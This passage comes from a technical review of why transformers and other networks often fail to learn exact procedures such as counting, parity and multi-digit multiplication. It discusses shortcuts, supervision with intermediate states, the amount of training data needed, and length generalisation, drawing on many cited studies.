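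The choice of training data can discourage a shortcut. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses a task in which two lengths are equal in every training sequence, so a rule based on position alone gets every training example right but fails on test sequences where the lengths differ. According to its theorems, the trained transformer avoids the positional rule if the training sequences are diverse enough. More examples of the same few lengths might therefore help less than fewer examples of many lengths.

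### Answers without steps

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, mention that a model can learn arithmetic from lines of text like "17 + 34 =". Such a line ends with the answer, 51, but omits the carried 1. Rows of asterisks in ordinary text rarely come with even an answer, which would be the number of asterisks.

Liu and colleagues trained networks to track rearrangements of five objects over 100 steps. The training data showed each intermediate state only with a certain probability. As the researchers lowered this probability, the transformers stopped finding good solutions, but the recurrent network found them at every setting.

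*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) varies how often the reasoning text used for training gives the current state. When models learned to write the state at every step, at most 3% of their correct answers came from incorrect reasoning, even when the researchers deliberately disturbed that reasoning. When the researchers inserted a state from a different problem, these models continued from it and solved that problem instead. Models that rarely wrote the state often reached the right answer by a wrong derivation after such disturbances. If the training text never gave the state, writing out the reasoning was no better than answering directly, so a text can look like a worked solution and still do little to teach the procedure.

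Neither experiment measured how often ordinary text records states. Worked solutions and program logs contain them, and a model trained on a lot of code and mathematics will have seen many. Yehudai and colleagues gave this as the reason some small models counted better than others of similar design. The claim that text records answers more often than states is therefore plausible for counting rows of asterisks but weaker for procedures people often write out, such as long division.

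### Multiplication

Multiplication is a good test of the argument because its intermediate state is easy to write down. Here is 47 × 68, starting with the units:

| Place | Products of digits | Carry from the previous place | Running value | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 8 = 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 |
| Tens | 7 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 74 | 5 | 79 | 9 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 6 = 24 | 7 | 31 | 1 |
| Thousands | none | 3 | 3 | 3 |

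The running value is the state, and it determines both the digit to write and the carry for the next place. An input-answer pair contains 47, 68 and 3196, but not the running values 56, 79 and 31.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made multiplication a well-known example with *Faith and Fate*, which is now of historical interest. They found that ChatGPT got 55% of products of two three-digit numbers right and GPT-4 got 59%, with accuracy falling to nearly zero as the numbers grew. To rule out a lack of practice, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products, nearly all that exist up to a chosen size. It was almost perfect on unseen products of those sizes but failed on larger ones. Continuing the training for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of 50,000 dollars, didn't help.

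Dziri and colleagues also predicted which shortcuts a model would pick up. For each digit of the product, they calculated how much knowing a few input digits reduces the uncertainty about it. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and its first digit depends largely on their first digits. The models learned these patterns and often got the first and last digits right when the rest of the answer was wrong.

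Training on written steps did not teach GPT-3 a procedure that worked on larger numbers. In one test, the model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size missing from its training, and 82.3% of its correct answers came after at least one mistake in the steps. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised some of these products.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) asked what training on answers alone fails to teach. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, the Chicago work mentioned at the start of the report, they trained small transformers from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers and tested them on 1,000 others. They wrote all numbers with the units digit first.

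In one variant, the training examples at first included the written steps with running sums. After each pass through the data, the software removed eight more tokens from the beginning of the steps, until only the question and the answer remained. This method is called implicit chain of thought, because the final network answers without writing any steps. In another variant, the network never saw written steps. Instead, a small linear readout on its second layer had to predict the running value for each digit of the answer, and the researchers added the readout's error to the ordinary loss:

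total loss = next-token loss + λ · (average squared error of the predicted running values),

where λ sets the weight of the added part. The results were:

| Training | Layers | Whole products right |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 2 | about 1% |
| Answers only | 12 | about 1% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 2 | 100% |
| Answers, plus predicting the running value | 2 | 99% |

The two-layer design can represent four-digit multiplication, since it reached 100% when trained differently. Adding ten layers without changing the training made no difference.

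The networks trained on answers alone still got about 81% of individual digits right. They learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first and the third-lowest later, but never the four in the middle, which depend on the most products and carries. This pattern fits Dziri and colleagues' prediction about the ends of an answer. It also explains how a network can get most digits right but almost no whole products. A network that got six of the eight digits right and guessed the other two at random would score about 78% on digits and 1% on whole products.

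When Bai and colleagues swapped single digits in the question, the middle digits of this network's answer didn't respond to all the digits they should depend on. The network trained with disappearing steps didn't have this problem. Its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at various positions, and its second layer collected the ones needed for each digit of the answer.

This failure differs from the example of f and g because the network trained on answers alone had not found any function that fits the data. It was right on only about 1% of its training examples. Bai and colleagues conclude that gradient descent, which trains a network by repeated small adjustments, got stuck at a poor solution that no small change could improve. The running values helped by giving training intermediate results to improve.

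Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, cites a study that raised accuracy on five-digit products from 0% to 99.9% without supervising running values. The study's changes included writing the answer in reverse order, adding layers and starting with short numbers. Wei instead replaces the transformer with a network of only 321 parameters. The paper arranges the products of binary digits in a grid and trains the network to update each cell from its neighbours. The training examples are single correct steps from random intermediate states of the calculation, for numbers of 2 to 6 bits. Applied repeatedly, the network multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without an error in any test.

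Wei takes this as proof that multiplication was never intrinsically hard. But the network had a lot of help, since the grid already contains all the digit products and the designer had to know the procedure to supply the correct next steps. Transformers trained on the same steps also predicted single steps perfectly but failed when they had to apply them repeatedly, so training on the right steps is not always enough, and the design still matters.

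### Common answers and rare ones

If training on text gives a function that is reliable only where examples are dense, accuracy should depend on how common the right answer is. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested this on counting. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lists of 1 to 100 letters or words, 30 lists of each length, and estimated from a billion words of web text how common each number is. The values below are rank correlations with accuracy, ignoring the sign:

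| Model and task | Size of the number | How common the number is |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, words | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4, words | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5, letters | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4, letters | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Small numbers are also common ones, so a further test separated the effects of size and frequency. It compared numbers at least twice as common as their close neighbours, up to two above or below, with those neighbours. Accuracy was much higher on the common numbers, although the average size of the two groups was the same. In one example, GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 for a row of 29.

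McCoy and colleagues motivate such predictions with Bayesian reasoning. In a made-up example, a model's internal estimate of a row's length fits 29 better than 30, by 5 to 4, but 30 is five times as common in text. Multiplying each fit by how common the number is gives 5 to 20, so the best guess is 30, with a probability of 80%. This is a sensible way to predict text from an uncertain estimate, but it can't improve a count that is already exact.

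The effect also appears in tasks other than counting. The 2024 version of the study tested five models on 11 tasks, including a cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. GPT-4 also does better on familiar versions of a task. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit conversion, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. McCoy and colleagues claim only that unlikely answers are harder for language models, and they explicitly don't claim that models can't give them.

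In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason step by step. o1 did much better overall, especially on rare versions of tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote more tokens before giving an unlikely answer.

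In Dai and Fan's scans of current models, models give round numbers as wrong answers mainly when the count exceeds their counting capacity. A preference for common answers can therefore explain which wrong number a model gives, but not why it loses count at 50 or at 300.

### When training does find the rule

The best-known counterexample to the pessimistic argument is modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to evidence that small transformers trained on modular addition can learn a fully general algorithm, instead of just storing the sums in their training data and getting the others wrong. Networks sometimes learn the general algorithm long after they have fitted all their training examples, a phenomenon called grokking. Dziri and colleagues cite the explanation that such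 tasks allow both a memorised and a general solution, and that the general one takes longer to learn.

This shows that training can find the right function even when the pairs don't determine it. The example is less encouraging for counting. Every number on the clock can appear in training, so the network only has to fill gaps in a finite table, whereas the test inputs for f and g lie outside the range covered in training. *Faith and Fate* found no grokking, despite training on 1.8 million products for long enough to look for it.

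Transformers can also partly recover a rule left out of their training. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) tests combinations of two operations on bits, such as a shift followed by an exclusive-or. The researchers withheld 49 combinations, one at a time, and accuracy on the missing one ranged from 9.2% to 73.2%. Shifting right loses the last bit, so different inputs can give the same result, and the remaining examples provide less information about the missing rule. In those cases the networks learned approximations that fitted all their training examples. That matches the argument's prediction, and the higher scores show that related examples can narrow the choice of function considerably.

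Rewarding right answers can sometimes teach the steps as well. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which the model writes its own steps and only the final answer earns a reward. The task is to follow a chain of links. The transformers learned to follow it step by step, although much less efficient methods would also have solved the task. In one experiment, no training example needed more than four steps, and the model still succeeded on longer chains. The result is relevant to current models because developers use rewards of this kind, but a model can write down its place in a chain of distinct links, which it can't do in a row of identical asterisks.

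Developers can also supply the missing signal, as Bai and colleagues did with the running values. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out each state and to give more attention to recent tokens. These changes kept accuracy on parity perfect for unusual totals and longer sequences. But someone has to know the procedure and produce its steps, and a general-purpose model would need this for many procedures.

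### Exact learning as a separate goal

György and colleagues think that these remedies treat a symptom. In their view, developers measure the wrong thing. Statistical learning aims for a low average error over examples from some source. Exact learning, a term that Dana Angluin introduced in 1988, requires the right answer for every valid input. If e(x) is 1 when a model gets input x wrong and 0 otherwise, and p(x) is how often x occurs, the two goals are to minimise

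Σ p(x) · e(x) and max e(x).

A model that correctly counts rows of every length from 1 to 100 items except 29 has an average error of 0.01 if all lengths are equally common. Its worst-case error is 1, the same as a model that miscounts every row.

György and colleagues show that training data drawn evenly from all possible inputs may still not be enough. For example, one function checks whether the left of two binary numbers is larger than the right, and another checks whether it is larger or equal. The functions disagree only when the numbers are equal, which for random 32-bit numbers happens about once in 4.3 billion pairs. No learner can tell which function produced its examples until it sees an equal pair, and the number of examples it needs grows steeply with the length of the numbers.

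Training with the usual loss can also make a model less exact. György and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Guy Van den Broeck, in which a transformer started with parameters that solved a logic task exactly. Further training on next-token prediction, with examples of the same task, could destroy that solution. So for some tasks, training might reach f and then move away from it.

György and colleagues propose searching for inputs on which a model fails instead of relying on fixed tests, choosing training examples that determine the intended function, and teaching elementary steps. They tried teaching elementary steps on simple logic puzzles from two different generators. Earlier work had found that a network trained on answers from one generator was near-perfect on that generator's puzzles but did not do as well on the other's. György and colleagues trained a transformer on puzzles with written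 reasoning, and it scored 1.0 on the generator it had trained on and 0.999 on the other. This still fails their own standard of exact learning, which allows no errors.

A fixed network that has to answer with a single token can count exactly only up to some limit. Below that limit, rows of identical asterisks are unusually easy, because there is only one row of each length and developers could train and test on all of them. Mixed rows, in which a model has to pick out the items to count, have far too many variations to train and test on them all.

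One objection György and colleagues discuss is that ordinary training is working, and that models may become reliable enough for all practical purposes without a change of goal. They accept that this is possible but argue that even rare mistakes are unacceptable where they could be catastrophic.

Another objection is that an approximate learner can call an exact tool. McCoy and colleagues suggest something similar at the end of their study of o1, proposing added modules that run Python code. György and colleagues reply that a learned component still has to translate the problem for the tool and can get the translation wrong. They cite a system that translated mathematical statements into formal language correctly 76% of the time on familiar kinds of problem and 46% of the time on unfamiliar ones.

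That reply is stronger for open-ended reasoning than for counting a row of asterisks. The four-line counting program takes the row itself as input, so the model only has to call it and copy in every asterisk.

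## How the need for training data grows with the size of the task

The size of a state-tracking task depends on the length of the sequence, n, and the number of possible states, m. Parity has two states however long the sequence is, and addition modulo 5, where the total goes back to 0 after 4, has five. In ordinary counting, m grows with n, because a row of n items can contain anywhere from 0 to n asterisks.

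### How many rows there are

Each length has only one possible row of asterisks, so a lookup table with 50 entries covers every row of up to 50 asterisks but not a row of 51.

If the row mixes asterisks with dots and the task is to count the asterisks, each of the n places can hold either symbol, which makes 2^n different rows:

| Length | Rows of asterisks only | Rows mixing asterisks and dots | Possible totals |
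|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 32 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 11 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 21 |
| 30 | 1 | 1,073,741,824 | 31 |

There are 8.8 trillion mixed rows of length 43. For comparison, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on up to 6 trillion tokens.

No training set can cover all the possible rows, so a learner has to treat many of them alike. Counting allows this because the order of the symbols doesn't matter. A learner that ignores order has only n + 1 cases to learn for a row of n symbols, one for each possible total. At length 20, that is 21 cases instead of about a million. The examples don't state that order is irrelevant, but attention makes this easy to learn because it can take an average, which doesn't depend on order. Random rows still cover the 21 cases very unevenly, as in Liu and colleagues' parity experiment. Only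 about one row in a million contains twenty asterisks.

### Why parity is hard to learn

Parity also ignores order, so it has the same n + 1 cases, with only two possible answers. But if a new row differs from a training row in one place, its count differs by only 1 while its parity flips. A learner that relies on the most similar rows it has seen will get close to the right count but give the wrong parity.

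Theorists mostly study a harder version, hidden parity, in which only some positions matter and the learner doesn't know which. A row of length n has 2^n possible sets of positions, but each random example rules out about half of the remaining sets, so 40 examples are nearly always enough to determine the right one for rows of 30. A standard method for solving linear equations then finds it quickly. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) also notes that parity without noise in the examples is hard only if the learner has to be a neural network trained by gradient descent.

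Gradient descent works by small improvements, but in parity a partial solution doesn't reduce the error. Suppose the answer depends on three items and a network has found two of them. Its guess is right when the third item is a 0 and wrong when it is a 1, so it is right half the time, the same as random guessing. In counting, a network that takes account of two of the three items already has a lower average error than one that ignores them all.

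To make this precise, theorists assume that a learner never sees single examples, only averages over many examples, each with a small error. They call these averages statistical queries. Gradient descent comes close to this, because each step averages over a batch of examples. Singhal, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-ERM*, analyse a version that adjusts one parameter at a time. They prove that learning hidden parity takes a number of steps at least proportional to

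2^n · ε² / B^(3/2),

where B is the number of examples in a batch and ε is how far the accuracy has to exceed one half. Every added item doubles the number.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that a tree-shaped network that combines items in pairs has no false minima when learning parity, so there is always a path downhill from a half-learned state. The obstacle is that the path is nearly flat at first. Any such path has order at least n/2, which means roughly that a small step of size t lowers the loss by only about t^(n/2). For n = 20, a step of 0.1 would lower the loss by about one part in ten billion.

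The parity of a whole row is a special case because there is only one set of positions to find. The 2^n bound needs a large family of candidates, so it doesn't cover this case, though Singhal and colleagues list it among the exponentially hard ones. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) shows that whether a two-layer network learns this parity depends on its starting parameters. If they are +1 or −1 at random, gradient descent learns the parity in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the row's length. If they are drawn from a normal distribution, gradient descent with a little noise does no better than guessing in any polynomial number of steps.

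Intermediate results remove the barrier, at least in theory. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer can learn the parity of k items in log₂ k stages that gradually move the written steps inside the network, much as in Bai and colleagues' multiplication experiment. Each stage needs slightly more than n² examples. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) derive an upper bound on the error for parity. The bound grows linearly with the length when the model uses a chain of thought and exponentially when it doesn't. They assume an idealised learner that always finds a solution with small parameters on a flat part of the loss, which real training may not do.

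### Searching for a short program

Parity has a very short description. In Python, `x.count('1')%2` takes 14 characters. Suppose a program tries every possible piece of code in order of length and stops at the first one that fits all N examples. With L characters of code, an alphabet of 128 characters and a permitted risk δ of bad luck, the error on new rows is at most

(1/N) · (L · ln 128 + ln(2L²/δ)).

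For a program of 14 characters and a risk of 1%, the expression in brackets equals 78.5. About 790 examples therefore guarantee an error below 10%, and about 7,900 guarantee an error below 1%. The length of the row doesn't appear in the formula, so the guarantee is the same for rows of 20 and rows of 20,000. However, searching for the program can take a very long time, because there are about 3 × 10²⁹ strings of 14 characters.

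Singhal and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with GPT-5. They showed it 100 rows with their answers, asked for a short Python function, checked the function on 100 further rows, and allowed up to five attempts. This produced a program that computes the parity of a whole row of any length, and it did so at every training length from 20 to 100. They also trained a transformer with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 200 examples. It got every training example right but only between 49% and 51% of new rows. A smaller transformer trained on 100,000 examples of a hidden parity over ten positions also stayed near chance. Pretrained models did too, whether they were fine-tuned on 200 examples or given the examples in the prompt.

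GPT-5 had an advantage in this comparison. Its training text surely included parity many times, so the examples only had to pick out a function it had already learned, whereas the transformer had to learn the function from scratch. The result still shows that 200 examples contain enough information and that gradient training didn't extract it.

A theorem about transformers points the same way. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, ask how many examples a learner needs if it can always find the parameters that fit them best. For a simplified form of attention, the number grows in proportion to

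layers × parameters × log(length × parameters).

For a network with a million parameters, increasing the input length from 10 tokens to a million raises the bound on the number of training examples by a factor of only 1.7. The bound is too large to be useful for small experiments, since it is already around 100 million with six layers. Yang and colleagues explicitly leave out the computation needed to find the parameters, which is what makes parity hard to learn.

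### Measuring the smallest sufficient training set

Theorems like these give rates of growth but hardly any usable numbers. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured such numbers in more than 200,000 training runs. Their main task is adding a sequence of random numbers from 0 to m − 1 modulo m, which is parity when m = 2. A second task uses the 120 rearrangements of five objects, each a single token, so the network has 120 states to track. Training and test sequences always come from the same range of lengths, but no sequence appears in both sets.

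The researchers compared three forms of supervision. For the sequence 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 with m = 5, the running totals are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0, and a network may learn from:

- the answer only, which is 0;
- a chain of thought, in which it reads the whole sequence and then writes 2, 3, 3, 1, 0;
- an aligned chain of thought, in which it gives the running total at each item as it reads it.

The minimal sample size is the smallest number of training sequences from which a network learns the task. To find it, the paper's software starts with the largest training set available, at most 16 million sequences, and divides the size by 1,000 after each success until the network fails. Then it repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest size that failed and the smallest that worked. For parity with lengths up to 20, it tries about 2.1 million sequences, then 2,100, then 2, then about 1,050. At each size,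 the software trains up to 15 networks, with five random starts for each of three learning rates, and one success is enough. The published figures are therefore close to the least data that can work, and a single run would often need more.

The table gives the minimal sample sizes for parity on sequences of mixed lengths, from 2 up to the length shown. The transformer has six layers. The LSTM and the dense state-space model are recurrent networks with one layer. The state-space model updates its state by multiplying it by a matrix that depends on the current item.

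| Network | Supervision | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Answer only | 37 | 549 | not learned | not learned |
| LSTM | Answer only | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| Dense state-space model | Answer only | 6 | 27 | 38 | 70 |
| Transformer | Chain of thought | 36 | 198 | 744 | about 1,000 |
| LSTM | Chain of thought | 45 | 692 | 13,400 | 37,100 |
| Dense state-space model | Chain of thought | not learned | 511 | not learned | not learned |

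When trained on answers only, the transformer needs a large share of all the sequences that exist. There are only 60 sequences of zeros and ones with lengths from 2 to 5, and the researchers keep up to a fifth of them for testing, so the 37 the transformer needs are most of the rest. Up to length 10 there are 2,044 sequences, and it needs about a third of those available for training. Up to length 20 there are about 2.1 million, and even after training on nearly all of them, the transformer didn't learn to answer the 2,000 or so held back for testing. The LSTM learned the same task from 64 sequences.

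A shortage of data therefore doesn't explain the transformer's failure at length 20, and neither does the design, since a single layer can represent parity using the total. Training stopped after 250,000 steps, when the network had seen each sequence about eight times, and much longer training might have worked. Liu and colleagues' transformers learned parity on sequences of 100 symbols, but they had to output the state after every symbol, which is the aligned format. In that format, Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformer also learned parity up to length 30, from 11,700 examples, while the LSTM needed two.

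Transformers and recurrent networks do best with opposite formats. A transformer does best when it writes the running totals after reading the sequence, because it can then look up both the last total and the next item. With m = 5 and lengths up to 20, it needs 1,700 examples in this format and 2 million in the aligned format, where it reports the total at each item. A recurrent network has to carry everything in its state, so it does well in the aligned format and badly if it has to remember the whole sequence and go through it again afterwards.

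The chain-of-thought figures look better than they would in use because the researchers tested each step with the correct earlier steps in place. A network that writes its own steps has to continue from any mistakes it makes.

### More states

The minimal sample size also rises with the number of states. These are the figures for mixed lengths up to 5:

| States (m) | Transformer, chain of thought | Transformer, answer only | LSTM, answer only | Dense state-space model, answer only |
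|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 37 | 16 | 6 |
| 5 | 148 | 2,600 | 387 | 118 |
| 10 | 427 | not learned | 2,200 | 573 |
| 20 | 1,000 | not learned | not learned | 3,000 |
| 100 | 5,800 | not learned | not learned | not learned |

A network that works step by step has to learn what each item does to each state, which is a table of m × m updates. The table has four updates for parity and 10,000 for m = 100. Even 10,000 is tiny compared with the number of sequences for m = 100, which is 10 billion at length 5 alone. The transformer's 5,800 examples contain about 14,500 updates, so each of the 10,000 appeared fewer than two times on average, and many must have been missing. The transformer probably inferred those from the pattern of addition. When the examples give only final answers, they never show an update by itself, except in sequences of length 2.

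### The sharing factor

The transformer looks much better if all sequences have the same length. With a chain of thought, it then learns parity from 10 examples at length 5, 16 at length 10, 19 at length 20 and 20 at length 30. Mixed lengths up to 30 take about 1,000. A learner that had found the update rule could use it at any length, so mixing lengths should cost it little. Ebrahimi and colleagues turned this into a number. Let N₂, N₃ and so on be the minimal sample sizes for networks that each learn one length, and let N_joint be the minimal size for one network that learns all lengths up to L. The sharing factor is

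κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint.

Suppose each of the nine lengths from 2 to 10 takes 30 examples to learn on its own. If one network can learn all nine from 30 examples in total, κ is 270/30 = 9. If examples of one length don't help with any other, the network needs 270 examples and κ is 1. A value below 1 means that training nine separate networks would take fewer examples.

For addition modulo 5 with lengths from 2 to 10, the transformer with an ordinary chain of thought has a sharing factor of 0.28, so one network for all lengths needs about 3.6 times as many examples as nine networks trained on one length each, combined. It needs 33 examples at length 5 and 30 at length 10, but 1,100 for the mixture of lengths. With answers only or aligned steps, the transformer's factor is around 1 or lower, while the recurrent networks have factors well above 1. With an ordinary chain of thought,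 the recurrent networks have factors of about 1.

Ebrahimi and colleagues interpret 0.28 as destructive interference, in which separate solutions for each length compete for the network's capacity. But the factor measures only how much training data is needed, not what happens inside the network. A shortage of capacity also seems unlikely in a network of nearly five million parameters that can learn any one length from 30 examples. A more likely reason is that mixed lengths make it harder for the network to keep track of its position in the row. In a chain of thought for ten items, the item to add next is always ten tokens back, so a network trained only on this length can learn to look ten tokens back. With mixed lengths, the distance varies, and the network has to work out which item comes next. A person who counts a row of asterisks and writes down only the running totals also has to keep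 track of their place.

The mixture itself can also lower the factor, because an even mix of lengths has to be large enough for the length that needs the most examples. That can't explain 0.28, since all lengths need about the same number of examples in this format, but it may lower the transformer's factor when it trains on answers only, where the number needed rises steeply with length.

The pattern holds across several transformer designs. Two-layer transformers need similar numbers of examples, and variants modelled on Llama 3 and Pythia, which use rotary positional encodings, have similar sharing factors. The results for rearranging five objects also look similar. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) reports a separate case in which a transformer learned to rearrange three objects correctly on its training sequences but got unseen sequences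 wrong.

### Putting known parts together

Counting a row consists of simpler skills, such as moving to the next item and adding 1. A learner that has mastered the parts of a task might need few examples of the whole task. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024), Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues tested this by training transformers of Meta's LLaMA design from scratch.

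In one task, the last two letters of each word give the first two letters of the word to jump to, and the model has to write down the word to the right of every word it lands on. The model also learned the parts of this task, which are copying words, copying them in reverse, and following the jumps. It needed a million examples to learn the combination, roughly ten times as many as for all the parts together, and training on the parts did not significantly reduce that number. In a second task, the model has to keep count of the jumps, and learning the combination took almost ten times as many examples as learning the parts.

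The examples again contained enough information to learn the task. Thomm and colleagues wrote a simple search procedure with 121 adjustable settings that could call the parts as ready-made operations, and it found the right combination from a single example. Training on intermediate results also helped: a smaller transformer that had to predict them partway through its layers learned the jumping task from 300,000 examples, while the larger model without this training learned nothing from that many. These models were trained from scratch on artificial tasks, and the result is now mainly of historical interest for what language models can do. But it does show that networks that have learned the parts of a procedure don't necessarily reuse them.

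### Wider networks or more steps

A network that tries to combine the whole sequence at once also has to grow with the sequence. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, prove this for two-layer networks without attention. The task is the same as Ebrahimi and colleagues': combine n items with m possible values into one result. For addition modulo m, the number of hidden units for an exact solution is

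(n + 1) · 2^(n−1) · ⌊m/2⌋,

where ⌊m/2⌋ is m/2 rounded down. With m = 5, this is 192 units for five items, 11,264 for ten and about 22 million for twenty. The researchers prove that exponential growth is unavoidable in general for such networks, and 2,205 training runs with different sizes followed the formula. They scored the networks over all possible sequences, so here the cost is the size of the network even when there are plenty of examples.

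Dividing the work into steps avoids the growth. Marchetti and colleagues construct a recurrent network that combines one item at a time, with a width that doesn't depend on n. They also construct a deep network that combines neighbouring items in pairs, as in adding up twelve asterisks in four rounds, which needs about log₂ n layers. Both constructions prove only that such networks exist. The recurrent networks they trained developed some of the constructed network's structure, but the researchers say they would need more evidence to show that training finds such solutions reliably, and they have none for the deep network. Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformer had enough layers to combine 20 items in pairs, but it didn't learn to do so from 2.1 million training sequences.

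### From small networks to large models

All of these networks are small, and most start from random parameters, so their sample sizes don't carry over to a model like GPT-5. A pretrained model has already learned the order of the numbers and been trained on many worked sums. Conde and colleagues needed only a few thousand words to teach GPT-4o to count r's. But pretraining isn't always enough. The pretrained models that Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned on parity with 200 examples still did no better than chance.

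Parity also exaggerates how hard counting is to learn, because a network that counts most of the items is already close to the right answer, and gradient descent can improve on that. This may partly explain why models can estimate quantities well before they can count exactly.

The gap between training on answers and training on steps probably does carry over to large models. A thousand parity examples with running totals are a tiny fraction of a training text of trillions of tokens, while 2.1 million examples with only answers weren't enough for a transformer to handle 20 items. A large model should therefore learn the procedures that its training text spells out, and learn poorly those it sees only as inputs and results. Ebrahimi and colleagues also suggest, without testing either idea, that the need for more data as length grows could help explain why models get worse in long contexts,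 and that agents that learn only from outcomes will have the same trouble.

A large-scale comparison of a transformer with a partly recurrent model shows a much smaller difference. In Olmo Hybrid, Merrill and colleagues replaced three quarters of the attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter transformer with recurrent layers that can track states. The new model reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with 49% fewer training tokens, and the same loss on web text with 35% fewer. At the end of basic pretraining it was better at mathematics but slightly worse at code, and it overtook the transformer on code only after further training. These savings are far smaller than the one on parity, which the LSTM learned from 64 examples while the transformer didn't learn it from millions. Most text doesn't depend on long chains of updates, so the advantage on ordinary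 text should be smaller. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear why a design that can express more formal problems should do better on unrelated tasks, and they offer a theory to explain it. They didn't test whether the hybrid can count to higher numbers.

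## Trained on short inputs, tested on long ones

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested their networks on sequences from the same range of lengths as the training data. A network that learned parity for up to 30 items was not tested on 31. The best test of whether a network has learned a procedure is length generalisation, which means giving right answers on inputs longer than any in training.

If a network is trained on rows of up to 50 asterisks, only longer rows can distinguish counting from the function min(n, 50), because the two give the same answers up to 50. A network that is still right on inputs several times as long as those it was trained on has very probably learned the procedure or something equivalent to it.

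Failure on long inputs is harder to interpret, because a network may have learned the right update and then lost the state to small numerical errors, or its positional encoding may not work that far into a text.

### Early experiments

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned four pretrained Google models, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters, on the parity of strings of 10 to 21 bits. All were nearly perfect at those lengths and much worse outside them, and the largest model did no better at other lengths than the smallest. Training runs with the same design, data and final loss could perform very differently on longer strings, depending on settings such as the learning rate.

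Anil and colleagues measure length by the number of state changes, which for parity is the number of ones. In one experiment every string had 30 bits, so the network had seen every position in training. It trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones and got these entirely right, but did no better than guessing on strings with fewer or more ones. They conclude, as Liu and colleagues also suspected, that the network adds up the ones and then converts the total into an answer. A network that works this way has learned no answer for totals outside its training range, such as 21.

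Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, made the comparison much broader. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks with sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on 41 to 500. These are the scores of the best network of each type, as percentages of output symbols right at the longer lengths:

| Task | Guessing | Transformer | Plain recurrent network | LSTM |
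|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5, without brackets | 20 | 24.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Sorting a string of symbols | 20 | 91.9 | 27.9 | 99.3 |

Sorting is only an apparent exception. It requires a network to track how many of each symbol there are, but the network never has to output a total. Each symbol is also scored separately, so a boundary that is off by one lowers the score only slightly.

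Delétang and colleagues treat success at these lengths as strong evidence that a network has learned the right algorithm. They don't claim that the network would succeed at every length, since their tests stop at 500.

### Reading the total off the position

When a text contains only a row of asterisks, the position of the last one equals the total. Training therefore rewards a network for answering "12" because the last asterisk is at position 12 as much as it rewards counting.

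This fails as soon as a row is longer than any in training. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) describes learned position vectors, like those in Yehudai and colleagues' networks, as inherently undefined for the extra positions. Encodings that follow a formula, such as sine waves, do have values for those positions, but the rest of the network never processed them in training. Delétang and colleagues found that a transformer's first-layer activations looked similar for sequences of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for 150.

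Chang and Bisk (2025), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, start numbering the positions at a random point in each example, a remedy from earlier work. A row of 50 asterisks might then occupy positions 37 to 86. Over many examples, training covers every position, and the network can no longer turn a position directly into an answer. It has to find the first asterisk and work out 86 − 37 + 1 = 50. They also tried giving each row a random increasing set of positions, which worked much worse.

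Shifted positions solve only part of the problem. Chang and Bisk treat unseen positions, number words that never occurred as answers, and totals larger than any in training as separate obstacles.

### Reciting to 150

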